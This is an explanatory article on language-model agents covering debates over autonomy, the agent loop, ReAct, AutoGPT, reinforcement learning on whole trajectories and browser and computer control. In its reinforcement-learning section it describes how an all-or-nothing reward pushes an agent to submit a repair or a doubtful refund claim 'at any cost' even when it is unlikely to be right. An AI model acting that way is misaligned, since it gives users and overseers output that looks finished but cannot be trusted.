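# Autonomous agents built from language models: multi-step tasks, browser and computer control, and the question of agency

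## What is being claimed when a language model is called an autonomous agent?

The software industry now uses "autonomous agent" to mean a program in which a language model works through a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Programmers released a first wave of such programs in the spring of 2023, and the large technology companies have since followed with "agents" for writing code, answering customers and running errands on the web. To call such a program an autonomous agent is to claim that it acts and that it does so by itself. Philosophers used both words long before programmers did and usually set stricter conditions for applying them, so two people can agree on everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is an autonomous agent.

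In *Transforming Agency* (2024), the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros stated the disagreement precisely enough to test. Their answer has two parts and leaves one question open. Understanding it requires a little background on how language models work and some care with the word "autonomous".

### Language models and the agent loop

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a short word or fragment of a word. In an example from Barandiaran and Almendros, a model given "Elephants don't play" may rate "chess" as likely, because the completed sentence is nearly the title of a well-known robotics paper. Software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a paragraph of prose takes hundreds of runs. What the network has learned is stored in numerical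 parameters called weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights, first to reduce the error in predicting the next token across a very large body of text, then usually to make the output follow instructions and earn better ratings from people. In ordinary use the weights don't change, so the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, it can use only what fits into its context window, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and is much larger in current models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself.

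A language model on its own produces text and stops. To make it do more, programmers surround it with software called a harness, which runs an agent loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The model's output names an action, the harness executes it and adds the result to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. The system's sensors bring information about its surroundings into the loop, mostly as web page text or screenshots, and its actuators let it change those surroundings, mostly through browser commands and simulated mouse and keyboard input.

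When an airline cancels a flight, a passenger might ask a system built on a language model to claim the refund. The system must find the booking email, open the airline's site, fill in a form and save the confirmation. Each step is easy, but the steps depend on one another. If the system copies the booking reference from the wrong email, the form will be wrong. The site may also offer a voucher when the passenger wants money. Nobody wrote a program for this airline's form in advance, so if the passenger comes back from lunch and finds the confirmation in a folder, she will probably say that the system did it by itself.

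### Two meanings of "autonomous"

An engineer would take her remark to be about supervision. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that artificial intelligence and robotics generally use "autonomy" to mean the ability to operate without human guidance, and that this usage assumes a fixed goal. A self-driving car chooses its own manoeuvres in traffic, but its designers have already decided that it should drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. Definitions of language-model agents make the same assumption. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying these agents, requires that a system maintain its state across interactions, plan in several steps, call on external tools and act without a person approving each step. The plans serve "user-specified goals", so by definition the goals come from outside the system. The explanatory text to the EU's AI Act (European Commission,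 *Recital 12*) similarly uses autonomy to mean some degree of independence from human involvement and some ability to run without human intervention.

This kind of independence comes in degrees. *ASTELD* uses a five-level scale that runs from systems that need an instruction for every action to systems that operate without human oversight. It places OpenClaw, the agent program it uses as a case study, as high as level four, where the agent breaks a complex goal into parts and carries it out from start to finish. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, states that no fully autonomous AI agents are in operation yet. Even the top level concerns only oversight, so a system could reach it while pursuing a goal that its owner typed in.

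Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "autonomy", and closer to its Greek roots, *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Totschnig, who finds the engineers' notion "oddly weak", follows Kant in holding that an autonomous being gives itself the law, meaning that it decides what its goal or principle of action will be. His example is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to attaining knowledge or realizing justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. "Independence of operation" is a fair name for the engineers' notion, and "self-government" for the philosophers'.

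A system can operate independently without governing itself. Once someone has loaded a washing machine and pressed a button, it lets in water, heats it, checks the temperature, drains, spins and unlocks the door, using sensors and actuators in a loop with no one in the room. No part of this process involves judging whether clothes ought to be clean. A student choosing between nursing and law may need more help than the machine, since her parents pay, a tutor advises her and a university has to admit her. But she largely governs herself, because she chooses for reasons that she takes as her own and can revise.

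The washing machine differs from an AI agent in that its makers specified every step, and engineers often refuse to call such a device autonomous. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* classes acting without human intervention as "mere automation" and also requires an autonomous system to put together and select courses of action from its understanding of the situation. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, gives fire alarms and airbags as examples of devices that have long acted without human control. It describes autonomous systems as taking on tasks so complex that nobody can program the right behaviour for each situation beforehand. The refund system passes both tests, or at least attempts what they require. It can therefore reach a goal more flexibly than the washing machine can, but the goal still comes from outside the system.

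Technical standards differ on whether an autonomous system can change its own goals. bidt contrasts a definition from the US standards institute NIST, in which human operators or another system assign the goals, with the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which calls a system autonomous if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention. The ISO definition resembles the philosophers' notion but is weaker, because a program that changed its goal at random would satisfy it, and nobody would say that program governs itself. Researchers also deliberately combine the technical and philosophical notions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as having several dimensions, and its experiments vary "self-directedness", which includes both freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own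 goals and means.

Philosophers disagree about what self-government requires beyond a change of goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the usual conditions into competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires one acts on are in some sense one's own. Desires can be one's own even if they come from outside influence, since people take many of their values from parents and schools, and the encyclopedia holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous. The argument that a language model's goals cannot be its own because they come from training would therefore disqualify people too, unless it included some account of how training differs from upbringing.

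*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over the pursuit of its goals, regardless of whether those goals came from training, from construction or from an owner who permanently handed them over. The refund system is not autonomous under this definition as long as the passenger can call it off. It would become autonomous once everyone had given up that power, even if the system itself had not changed. This makes the definition useful for deciding who answers for an agent's conduct, but it conflicts with the view that self-government is a feature of the agent itself.

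### The verdict of *Transforming Agency*

Barandiaran and Almendros answer the question separately for each meaning of "autonomous agent". If it means an "automatic system that is efficient on a sequence of multiple tasks", then language models might already qualify, provided that they have important extensions, such as memory, planning routines and tools, and work within structured digital environments. The environment matters as much as the extensions. Automation works well in factories, they point out, because the assembly line constrains what can happen, and they propose that the internet now does for language what the assembly line did for manufacturing. An airline's refund page is more constrained than a queue at an airport desk, for example, because it has labelled fields, a submit button and an error message when a date is missing.

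If agency instead means what people experience in themselves as self-defining and self-governing beings, the currently known architecture of language models falls short, because a language model does not produce and sustain itself or generate the norms by which its operations count as success or failure. Barandiaran and Almendros classify such systems as automata, which carry out complex operations without human intervention but do not define their own identity or norms.

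They hedge both halves. They say "might" in the positive half because, in the same paper, they judge it too early to tell whether these systems can operate even "as if" they were genuine agents, which they call an open empirical issue. That judgement rests on benchmark results up to 2025, so it is likely to become outdated. The negative half applies to the architecture "as we know it", and they allow that new forms of agency may yet emerge in digital systems. They also suggest that the shortfall could be an intended safety feature, because a being that creates its own norms can accept commands and can also revolt.

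The refund system is not disqualified as an agent just because the passenger supplied its goal. A human assistant sent on the same errand also gets the goal from someone else, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a self-governing being can adopt an external norm as its own. The assistant has reasons for doing the errand, perhaps her pay or some pride in doing the job properly, and she might refuse if she thought the claim fraudulent. Language models also refuse some requests, after training to do so, which is part of why the question remains open. Who typed the request matters less than whether anything in the system guides its actions the way the assistant's reasons guide hers.

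### The open question, and what could settle it

Whether a language model counts as an autonomous agent depends on more than the definition chosen. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether a system can complete multi-step tasks efficiently and automatically without genuine agency.

If an automaton cannot reliably complete long tasks, a system that reliably got through hundreds of dependent steps would be evidence against the view that language models are not autonomous agents. If an automaton can, then getting a passenger a refund is no evidence that a system governs itself, and neither is completing a longer task. Barandiaran and Almendros seem to lean towards this second possibility, but they write that so-called autonomous agents operate with some efficiency only by using exponential amounts of computation. These systems distribute the work among many models, plan and evaluate in parallel,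 or produce very long chains of written reasoning. If this redundancy makes up for a lack of purpose, the amount of computation a task takes is relevant evidence alongside the success rate.

Much of this can be measured. Anyone with a test site can record how often the refund goes through, how many steps pass before an error, how often a person has to step in, what the computing costs, and what happens when the airline redesigns its form. The behaviour of such systems can also give evidence of whether they ever pursue goals that nobody gave them. *Defining AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, from capability, its performance on benchmarks, and adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks can mislead about autonomy, because a system may complete the refund perfectly with the passenger approving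 every click, while an unsupervised one may fail.

Whether agency needs a living body or conscious experience is a conceptual question, and so is what makes a goal one's own. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) ties the question about conscious experience to ongoing philosophical debates. No success rate will settle these questions, so people argue them by comparing cases and working out what each definition would commit them to.

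Whether a system can reliably complete long tasks without having agency is an open question that requires both measurement and conceptual work. A single clear example would show that it is possible. Measurement can establish that a system is reliable, but whether it lacks agency depends on what agency requires, and a definition can settle that before any test begins. Someone who defines an agent as anything that completes tasks unaided will deny that such an example could exist, while someone who holds that only living things act will count any language model that reliably completes long tasks as one.

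## How is a language model made to carry out many steps?

Without a harness, a model asked to claim a refund can write "search the mailbox for the cancellation notice", but it has no access to a mailbox. On the next run, it will have no record of writing that line unless the line is included in its input.

### The loop

Most of the machinery fits into eight lines of pseudocode:

```
history = [task, list of available commands]
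for step in 1 to step_limit:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finish":
        return action.answer
    observation = execute(action)
    history = history + [action, observation]
return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

In the refund example, the history begins with the passenger's request and a list of commands such as `search_email` and `open_email`. On the first pass the model writes `search_email("flight cancelled")`. The harness recognises the command, searches the mailbox and adds the results to the history. Suppose these are a newsletter, a cancellation notice and a receipt for an older trip. On the second pass the model processes the request, its first command and the three results, and writes `open_email(2)`. The harness adds the text of the notice, which gives a flight number but no booking reference. On the third pass the model might search for the flight number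 and find the booking confirmation. The reference is then in the history, so the model can copy it into the airline's form on a later pass.

What the model writes on each pass determines the order of the steps, since the code contains nothing about flights or refunds. The harness provides continuity between passes by keeping a list.

That list also makes long runs expensive. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends everything, the fiftieth call contains 50,000 tokens and the fifty calls together contain nearly 1.3 million. (Software can avoid some of the work by storing its calculations for text that the model has already processed.)

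Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as typically just "LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It recommends stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of passes, and stresses that the agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step. For example, the model's statement that it has submitted the form is weak evidence compared with a confirmation page from the airline.

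### ReAct and AutoGPT

In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced *ReAct*, an influential early version of the loop in which a model produces thoughts as well as actions. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation, while a thought is only added to the history, where it can influence what the model writes next. A thought might split the task into parts, record which part is done, or note that a search failed and suggest another. Formally, *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language.

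The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. The prompt included a handful of worked examples, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations from a task that a person had solved.

ReAct's clearest gains came on tasks with many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where a player might have to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. Even an expert can need more than 50 steps. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of 134 unseen games, compared with 45% for the best prompt built from the same examples with the thoughts removed. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without them, while human experts reached 59.6%.

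ReAct's results on question answering were less impressive. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two or more Wikipedia passages, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for searching without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning from memory without searching. Searching changed the kind of mistake the model made. In a hand-checked sample, invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model worked from memory and none when it used ReAct. Reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47%, including cases where the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

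*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. It attributes ReAct's performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task to be solved, and finds that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts is responsible. Trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could disrupt performance. The original experiments also showed some sensitivity to the choice and order of examples. Yao and colleagues made six prompts for each type of household task by picking and ordering two examples out of three, and success ranged from 48% to 71% depending on the prompt. If the thoughts were improving the model's planning in general, one would expect the choice of examples to matter less. This critique concerns prompting, so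 it applies less directly to models since trained to act in a loop, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a model's written reasoning causes its next action.

AutoGPT made the loop widely known. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released the program on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a name, a role and a main objective with up to five sub-goals. The program then used GPT-4 to break the objective into subtasks and worked through them, browsing the web and saving files without further instructions. It quickly became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub and also became known for getting stuck.

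Many AutoGPT runs repeated the same steps because the program lost track of what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window. Once the record of a completed subtask drops out of the text that the model receives, the model starts the subtask again as if it were unfinished. AutoGPT also relied on its own assessment of its progress, so one mistake could lead to another with no person there to catch it. The journalist Avram Piltch wrote in *Tom's Hardware* that it might be "too autonomous to be useful", since it did not ask users to clarify what they wanted. At GPT-4's lowest price of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, a step with 6,000 tokens of history cost 18 cents for input alone, so a hundred wasted steps cost $18.

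### Five kinds of extension

Barandiaran and Almendros list five ways engineers extend a model to make it behave more like an agent: extended memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and several models working together. Most systems combine them. AutoGPT already had crude forms of some of these, which suggests that how well an extension works matters more than whether a system has it.

Extended memory addresses the finite context window. The system may write notes or to-do lists to a file and reread them later. In another technique, compaction, the model summarizes the history when it reaches a set length. The harness then discards the original text, and the run continues from the request and the summary. This may happen several times in a long run. The summary may omit something important, such as the passenger's remark that she won't accept a voucher. The system may also fail to act on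 information that the summary does contain. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent whose summary recorded an unresolved syntax error but proposed finishing without further action. The run failed its tests with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning, the agent's summary on the same task proposed checking the work before submitting it, and the run passed.

Planning strategies prompt the model to divide a task into smaller operations before it starts. In the simplest version, known as chain of thought, the model writes out how it will proceed and then follows its own text. More elaborate versions generate a tree of alternative plans and compare the branches. Barandiaran and Almendros report that models remain very limited in developing complex plans, perhaps because they have difficulty taking later text into account while producing earlier text. The studies they cite date from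 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. A plan can also fail because the model wrote it before seeing the environment. For example, a plan to press "Refund" fails on a site where refunds are under "Manage booking", unless the model revises the plan after seeing the page.

Self-evaluation means asking a model to review its output and correct it. Barandiaran and Almendros say that even a simple request to do this can improve performance dramatically, but they also cite evidence that models are not much better at telling good outputs from bad ones than at producing good ones. If the model has taken the booking reference from the wrong email, it may well approve the mistake when it reviews its work. Anthropic recommends using a separate model call for evaluation when the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the result. Software tests, when available, are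 more dependable than either kind of review because the model's misreadings don't affect them.

A language model acts through tools, such as a search engine, a programming console or another company's booking service. The harness describes each tool to the model, including its name and the information it needs, and the model writes a request in the prescribed format. Controlling a browser through the screen and mouse works on the same principle but brings its own difficulties. In November 2024 Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for defining such tools and interfaces. It lets developers write a connection to a service once and use it in any program that follows the protocol, instead of connecting each service to each agent program separately. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, the protocol has spread rapidly as a standard.

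Tool failures often have simple causes, and fixing them can make an agent seem more capable without any change to the model. When Anthropic built a coding agent, the model used relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder, and made mistakes after the agent moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They report spending more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

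Several models can also share a task. In what Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model divides up the work, delegates the parts to other models and combines their results. Engineers can also run the same task several times and take a vote. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that engineers use such methods to overcome limited memory, inconsistency and repeated failure. Each worker can start with a short history of its own, which helps with memory, but it then depends on what the orchestrator passes on. A worker filling in a form may accept a voucher if it wasn't told to refuse one. Voting helps only to the extent that the attempts make different mistakes. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of reasoning from a single model and took the majority answer, which raised accuracy on HotpotQA only modestly, from 29.4% to 33.4%.

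Developers first added most of these extensions through prompts and surrounding code. Barandiaran and Almendros note that by 2025, developers often used training to build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models.

### Learning from whole trajectories

Whereas ReAct gave the model examples, reinforcement learning trains it through practice. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. For an agent, the attempt is a whole trajectory, from the request to the final action.

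In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to repair faults in real programs. Each task consists of a report of the fault, a copy of the program's code and a set of tests that a correct repair will pass. The agent searches the code, edits it, runs commands and then submits its repair. The researchers selected 7,249 tasks from 21,336. The discarded tasks included any whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 trials, because such tests would make the agent's rewards partly random.

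They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model that solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 such repairs. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate them, except for the turns with formatting errors. That raised the score to 20.5%.

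Then came the reinforcement learning. For each problem the model produced ten complete trajectories. A trajectory earned a reward of 1 if the final repair passed the tests and 0 if it did not, with a deduction for taking too many steps. The training program compared each reward with the others in its group of ten to get an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for trajectory $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three of the ten repairs pass and none of the runs is too long. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Training makes every token the model wrote in a successful trajectory somewhat more probable and every token in a failed one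 somewhat less. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This way of comparing attempts comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and Golubev and colleagues used a refinement of it.

The model's score rose to 35.7%, and then to 39.0% after a second stage that allowed longer histories and twice as many turns. Given ten attempts at each problem, the final model solved 58.4% of them at least once, so it could find correct repairs for many problems that it didn't solve reliably.

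They also found that agents can loop more often as training goes on, a long-standing problem, if developers discard trajectories that overrun the context window. Developers commonly do this on the grounds that such trajectories add noise. But many of them are long because the agent is repeating itself, so a model trained without them is never penalised for looping.

A single score for a whole trajectory is very crude. Suppose the refund agent copies the wrong booking reference on its third turn and then performs forty steps on the airline's site perfectly. The claim fails, and training makes the forty good steps less probable along with the bad one. This is called the credit assignment problem. *TRACE* (2026) also points out that the final reward doesn't show which turns made the right answer more likely. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, puts typical agent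 trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and says they routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Training still works, presumably because good steps appear more often in successful trajectories than in failed ones, but it can take a great many trajectories for the difference to show.

Zhang also defines exactly how much credit a step deserves. It is the difference between the average reward after that step and the average reward if the system were returned to the same state, took a different step, and continued under the same conditions. A record of the text usually isn't enough to calculate this, because the outcome may depend on things the text leaves out. For example, an airline's server might have a hidden setting, and an agent might always happen to press the left button when the setting is off and the right button when it is on. If every claim succeeds, the log can't show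 whether the left button is better or worse on average. Zhang proves that text, actions and rewards alone may not be enough to determine even whether a step's credit is positive or negative. Engineers can restore a saved copy of some code and try again, but they can't easily do that with a live airline's system.

Most methods therefore use an approximation. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases its approximation on compaction. When the model summarises its history, it also cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The training program then matches similar turns across attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed attempt does, the program increases that turn's credit. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful attempt does, the program can apply an extra penalty. A turn cited in both kinds of attempt gets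 no special treatment, which stops the model from earning credit by citing everything.

They tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require repeated searches through a fixed collection of documents. Their results with Qwen3-32B make it possible to separate, roughly, the effect of compaction from the effect of assigning credit by turn:

| Training method | Compaction | Credit by turn | Correct answers |
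|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 10.8% |
| GRPO | No | No | 33.3% |
| SUPO | Yes | No | 36.9% |
| GiGPO | No | Yes | 38.2% |
| Self-Credit | Yes | Yes | 47.0% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from plain GRPO, the crude method. Better credit assignment adds a useful amount, but the test set has only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead of 5.6 percentage points over its closest competitor, a method called ECHO, amounts to about five questions. The penalty for repeated failures seems to matter a good deal. Without it, accuracy fell to 34.9%, and a smaller model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Assigning credit by turn doesn't always help. On GAIA, a set of research questions, a small Google model scored 13.3% after training with GiGPO, down from 23.4% before training.

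Another approach trains agents to recover from failure. In ordinary GRPO, each attempt starts afresh. *FC-SWE* (2026), from NVIDIA and Tsinghua University, gives the model the test feedback from a failed repair and trains it on the next attempt as well. It scores each attempt separately, so a successful recovery doesn't reward the failed attempt before it. A small model trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 52.8% within two, compared with 38.9% and 48.5% with GRPO. A verifier assisted the agent in this test, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Golubev and colleagues' 39.0%.

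Companies also use reinforcement learning in commercial products. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding model behind the Cursor editor, attributes the model's performance to further pretraining and reinforcement learning in conditions close to those in which the product is used. It lists making better use of longer-term training signals as future work, so the credit problem was evidently not solved there either.

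This kind of training moves some of the harness's work into the model's weights. A model that has learned to check its repairs before submitting them no longer needs that instruction in its prompt. But the model learns whatever behaviour the reward favours. Golubev and colleagues observe that an all-or-nothing reward encourages the agent to submit a repair "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to be right, because giving up earns no more than failing. A refund agent trained in the same way would likewise be encouraged to send a doubtful claim. The people who write the tests decide what counts as success, and how they write them partly determines how persistently the model pursues it.

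### Workflows and agents

A program can call a language model many times without letting the model decide what to do next. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which the programmer fixes the path in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. The company says its customers use the word "agent" for both.

A programmer could build the refund system as a workflow. The code would search the mailbox, ask the model to pick out the cancellation notice, ask it to extract the booking reference, check that the reference had the right number of characters and enter it in the form. The model would read text at two steps but never choose the next step. The workflow would probably be cheaper than an agent and easier to test, but it would break if the airline added a page the programmer had not foreseen, such as a voucher offer. An agent could read that page and decline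 the offer, but it could also misread the page and accept.

Anthropic advises using the simplest design that works. Workflows suit well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, while agents suit open-ended tasks, where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. Some designs fall between the two. In the orchestrator-workers arrangement, which Anthropic classes as a workflow, the central model chooses the subtasks, so the code fixes only part of the path.

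This distinction depends on what chooses the steps, not on whether the system runs unsupervised. An agent still chooses its own steps even if a person must approve every click, and a workflow can process refunds all night with nobody watching.

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, draws the same contrast and credits agents with "persistence toward goal completion". In the eight-line loop, much of this persistence comes from the harness, which keeps the request in the history and runs the model again until the model writes "finish" or the steps run out. It is therefore weaker evidence that the goal matters to the agent than similar persistence would be in a person.

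## How does such a system use a browser, a mouse and a keyboard?

The refund agent could search the mailbox because a programmer had written `search_email` for it, but nobody has written `claim_refund`. The airline offers a web form designed for a person with a screen and a mouse, so the harness has to turn the page into input for a language model and the model's text into clicks and keystrokes.

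### What the model receives

Suppose the form ends with a button labelled "Submit claim". Harnesses present such a button to a model in several formats:

| Format | What the model gets for the button | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | `<button id="rf7" class="btn-main">Submit claim</button>`, amid all the other code | Exact text and links | Very long on most commercial sites |
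| Accessibility tree | `button "Submit claim" [ref_7]` | Short, and the model can click by reference | Omits whatever the page draws as a picture |
| Screenshot | A patch of an image, with the words on it | Works for any program with a window | The model has to supply coordinates |
| Screenshot with numbered elements | The same patch inside a box numbered 14 | The model picks a number instead of a point | Depends on the software that draws the boxes |

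Page code is the oldest of these formats and the most wasteful, since most of it is styling, scripts and menus. It can also be incomplete, because many sites send a nearly empty page and then build the form with JavaScript. A harness that reads only the original file may never find the button.

Browsers maintain an accessibility tree, which lists each element on a page with its role and name so that screen readers can read the page aloud to blind users. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documents a command, `read_page`, that returns this tree as text and gives every element a reference. The model can then specify a click on `ref_7`, and the harness looks up the element. The reference still works if an advert loads and pushes the element down the page. According to Anthropic, reading the tree of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. On a very large page, the harness should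 cut the output at 50,000 characters, and the model can then read one branch at a time. Playwright, a widely used browser automation library, works in much the same way.

The tree contains only what the site's developers have exposed. If an airline's seat map is a "canvas", a single region in which a script draws an image, the tree has no entry for seat 14C. Embedded video, remote desktops and some frames from other sites cause similar problems. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* guide therefore recommends references for ordinary buttons and links, and mouse coordinates for maps, drawing programs and custom controls. References also expire when the page changes substantially. The harness then has to return an error, and the model reads the page again.

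Screenshots avoid these gaps because every program with a window produces an image. They cost more than one might expect, though. For recent Claude models, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the number of tokens in an image as

$$\left\lceil \frac{\text{width}}{28} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{\text{height}}{28} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A full 1920 by 1080 screen comes to 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. Reduced to 1280 by 720, it comes to 46 × 26 = 1,196. The smaller picture saves more than half the tokens but blurs small print and small buttons.

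Set-of-Mark, a technique from 2023, numbers each element in a screenshot that the model might need to use, so the model can answer "14" instead of estimating a position. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026) describes a browser agent that uses a separate vision model to produce the boxes around elements. The harness then adds facts from the page code that the picture may not make clear, such as whether a menu is open or a filter is active. Some boxes contain two controls. In a menu that reads "United States ▼", the large label and the small arrow can do different things, and software that chooses the larger target will keep clicking the label, so SuperBrowser splits the box in two. Mostafa and Saha, who work for the company that makes SuperBrowser, report 89.47% success on 66 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 66 gives that percentage.

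### What the model can write back

OpenAI's computer tool supports nine actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot. These are enough to operate most programs with a window. Anthropic's desktop tool has 17 commands, including one that enlarges part of the screen, and its browser tool has 27. Most of the additional browser commands use the page's structure. With `find`, for example, the model can describe an element in ordinary words, such as "add to cart button", and get up to 20 matches. With `form_input`, it can set the value of a field without clicking on it or typing.

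Anthropic leaves four other browser commands off unless a developer enables them. One uploads files and another runs JavaScript inside the page. Both can do more than a mouse can, which is presumably why they are off by default.

The model needs a wait command because it receives still screenshots and cannot watch a page load. If the harness takes a screenshot too early, the model may see the old page and press "Submit claim" a second time. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the instructions that came with Anthropic's first computer-use tool in 2024, which warned the model that applications take time to start and told it to try another screenshot if a window had not opened.

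Models can also write several actions at once, which saves time and money. A typical batch is to click a search box, type a query and press Enter, and the harness performs all three before calling the model again. If one action fails, the harness skips the rest and reports them as not executed, because the model planned them assuming the earlier ones would work. But the harness detects only certain failures. If a click lands on the wrong field, the harness still counts it as successful and types the text there. The model can then detect the mistake only from the next screenshot, if at all.

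### Filling in the refund form

Imagine that the airline's page fills a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels and that the harness reduces each screenshot to 1280 by 720. With one action per turn, the run might go like this:

| Turn | The model writes | The harness does | The new screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a screenshot | Captures and shrinks the screen | An empty form |
| 2 | Click at (640, 300) | Clicks at (960, 450) | A cursor in the "Booking reference" field |
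| 3 | Type "K7QX2M" | Sends six keystrokes | The reference in the field |
| 4 | Click at (412, 388) | Clicks at (618, 582) | "Refund to card" selected |
| 5 | Click at (640, 520) | Clicks at (960, 780) | An error: the flight date is missing |
| 6 | Click at (640, 344) | Clicks at (960, 516) | A cursor in the "Flight date" field |
| 7 | Type the date | Sends the keystrokes | The date in the field |
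| 8 | Click at (640, 520) | Clicks at (960, 780) | A confirmation number |

On the second turn, the model has to choose a target and work out where it is. The target follows from the task, since the form asks for a reference and the history contains one. The position comes from the image, where the centre of the field lies 640 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top. The real screen is larger than that image, so the harness has to scale the numbers up before it moves the mouse:

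$$x_{\text{screen}} = 640 \times \frac{1920}{1280} = 960 \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = 300 \times \frac{1080}{720} = 450$$

A harness that skipped this step would click at (640, 300) on the real screen, 320 pixels too far left and 150 too high. The error grows with distance from the top left corner, so a test on a button near that corner might still pass. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) names mismatched sizes as the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. A mismatch could arise without the developer's knowledge because Anthropic's service used to shrink oversized screenshots automatically, and the model's coordinates then referred to the smaller image. The August 2026 version of the tool rejects oversized images instead.

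Recent Claude models accept images of up to about 3.75 megapixels, so they could take this screen at full size. The 4.6 generation from early 2026 was limited to about 1.15 megapixels, which is enough for a 1280 by 720 screenshot but not a 1920 by 1080 one.

On the fourth turn the target is a small round button, perhaps 16 pixels wide on the screen and 11 in the reduced image. Anthropic finds that clicks on ordinary buttons and text fields are reliable at sensible resolutions, but accuracy falls for checkboxes, small arrows and toggles. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display shrinks to roughly five pixels in the reduced image. The model can enlarge the region before clicking, or move through the form with the Tab key instead of the mouse. If it chooses "Travel voucher" by mistake, the next screenshot will show the mistake, and the model has a chance to correct it before submitting.

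On the fifth turn, the harness clicks in the right place but the claim doesn't go through, and the new screenshot is the model's only evidence of this.

Some drop-down menus don't appear in screenshots because the operating system draws them outside the part of the browser that the harness captures. The model opens a menu and gets back a picture without one, which looks like incompetence to an observer. Using keyboard commands or setting the field's value directly avoids the problem.

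The same form takes less work with the accessibility tree. The model reads the page once, gets a reference for each field, and can set the booking reference, the date and the payment method in a single batch before clicking `ref_7`. It doesn't have to scale any coordinates, but it would still need to read the page again at the end to find the confirmation number.

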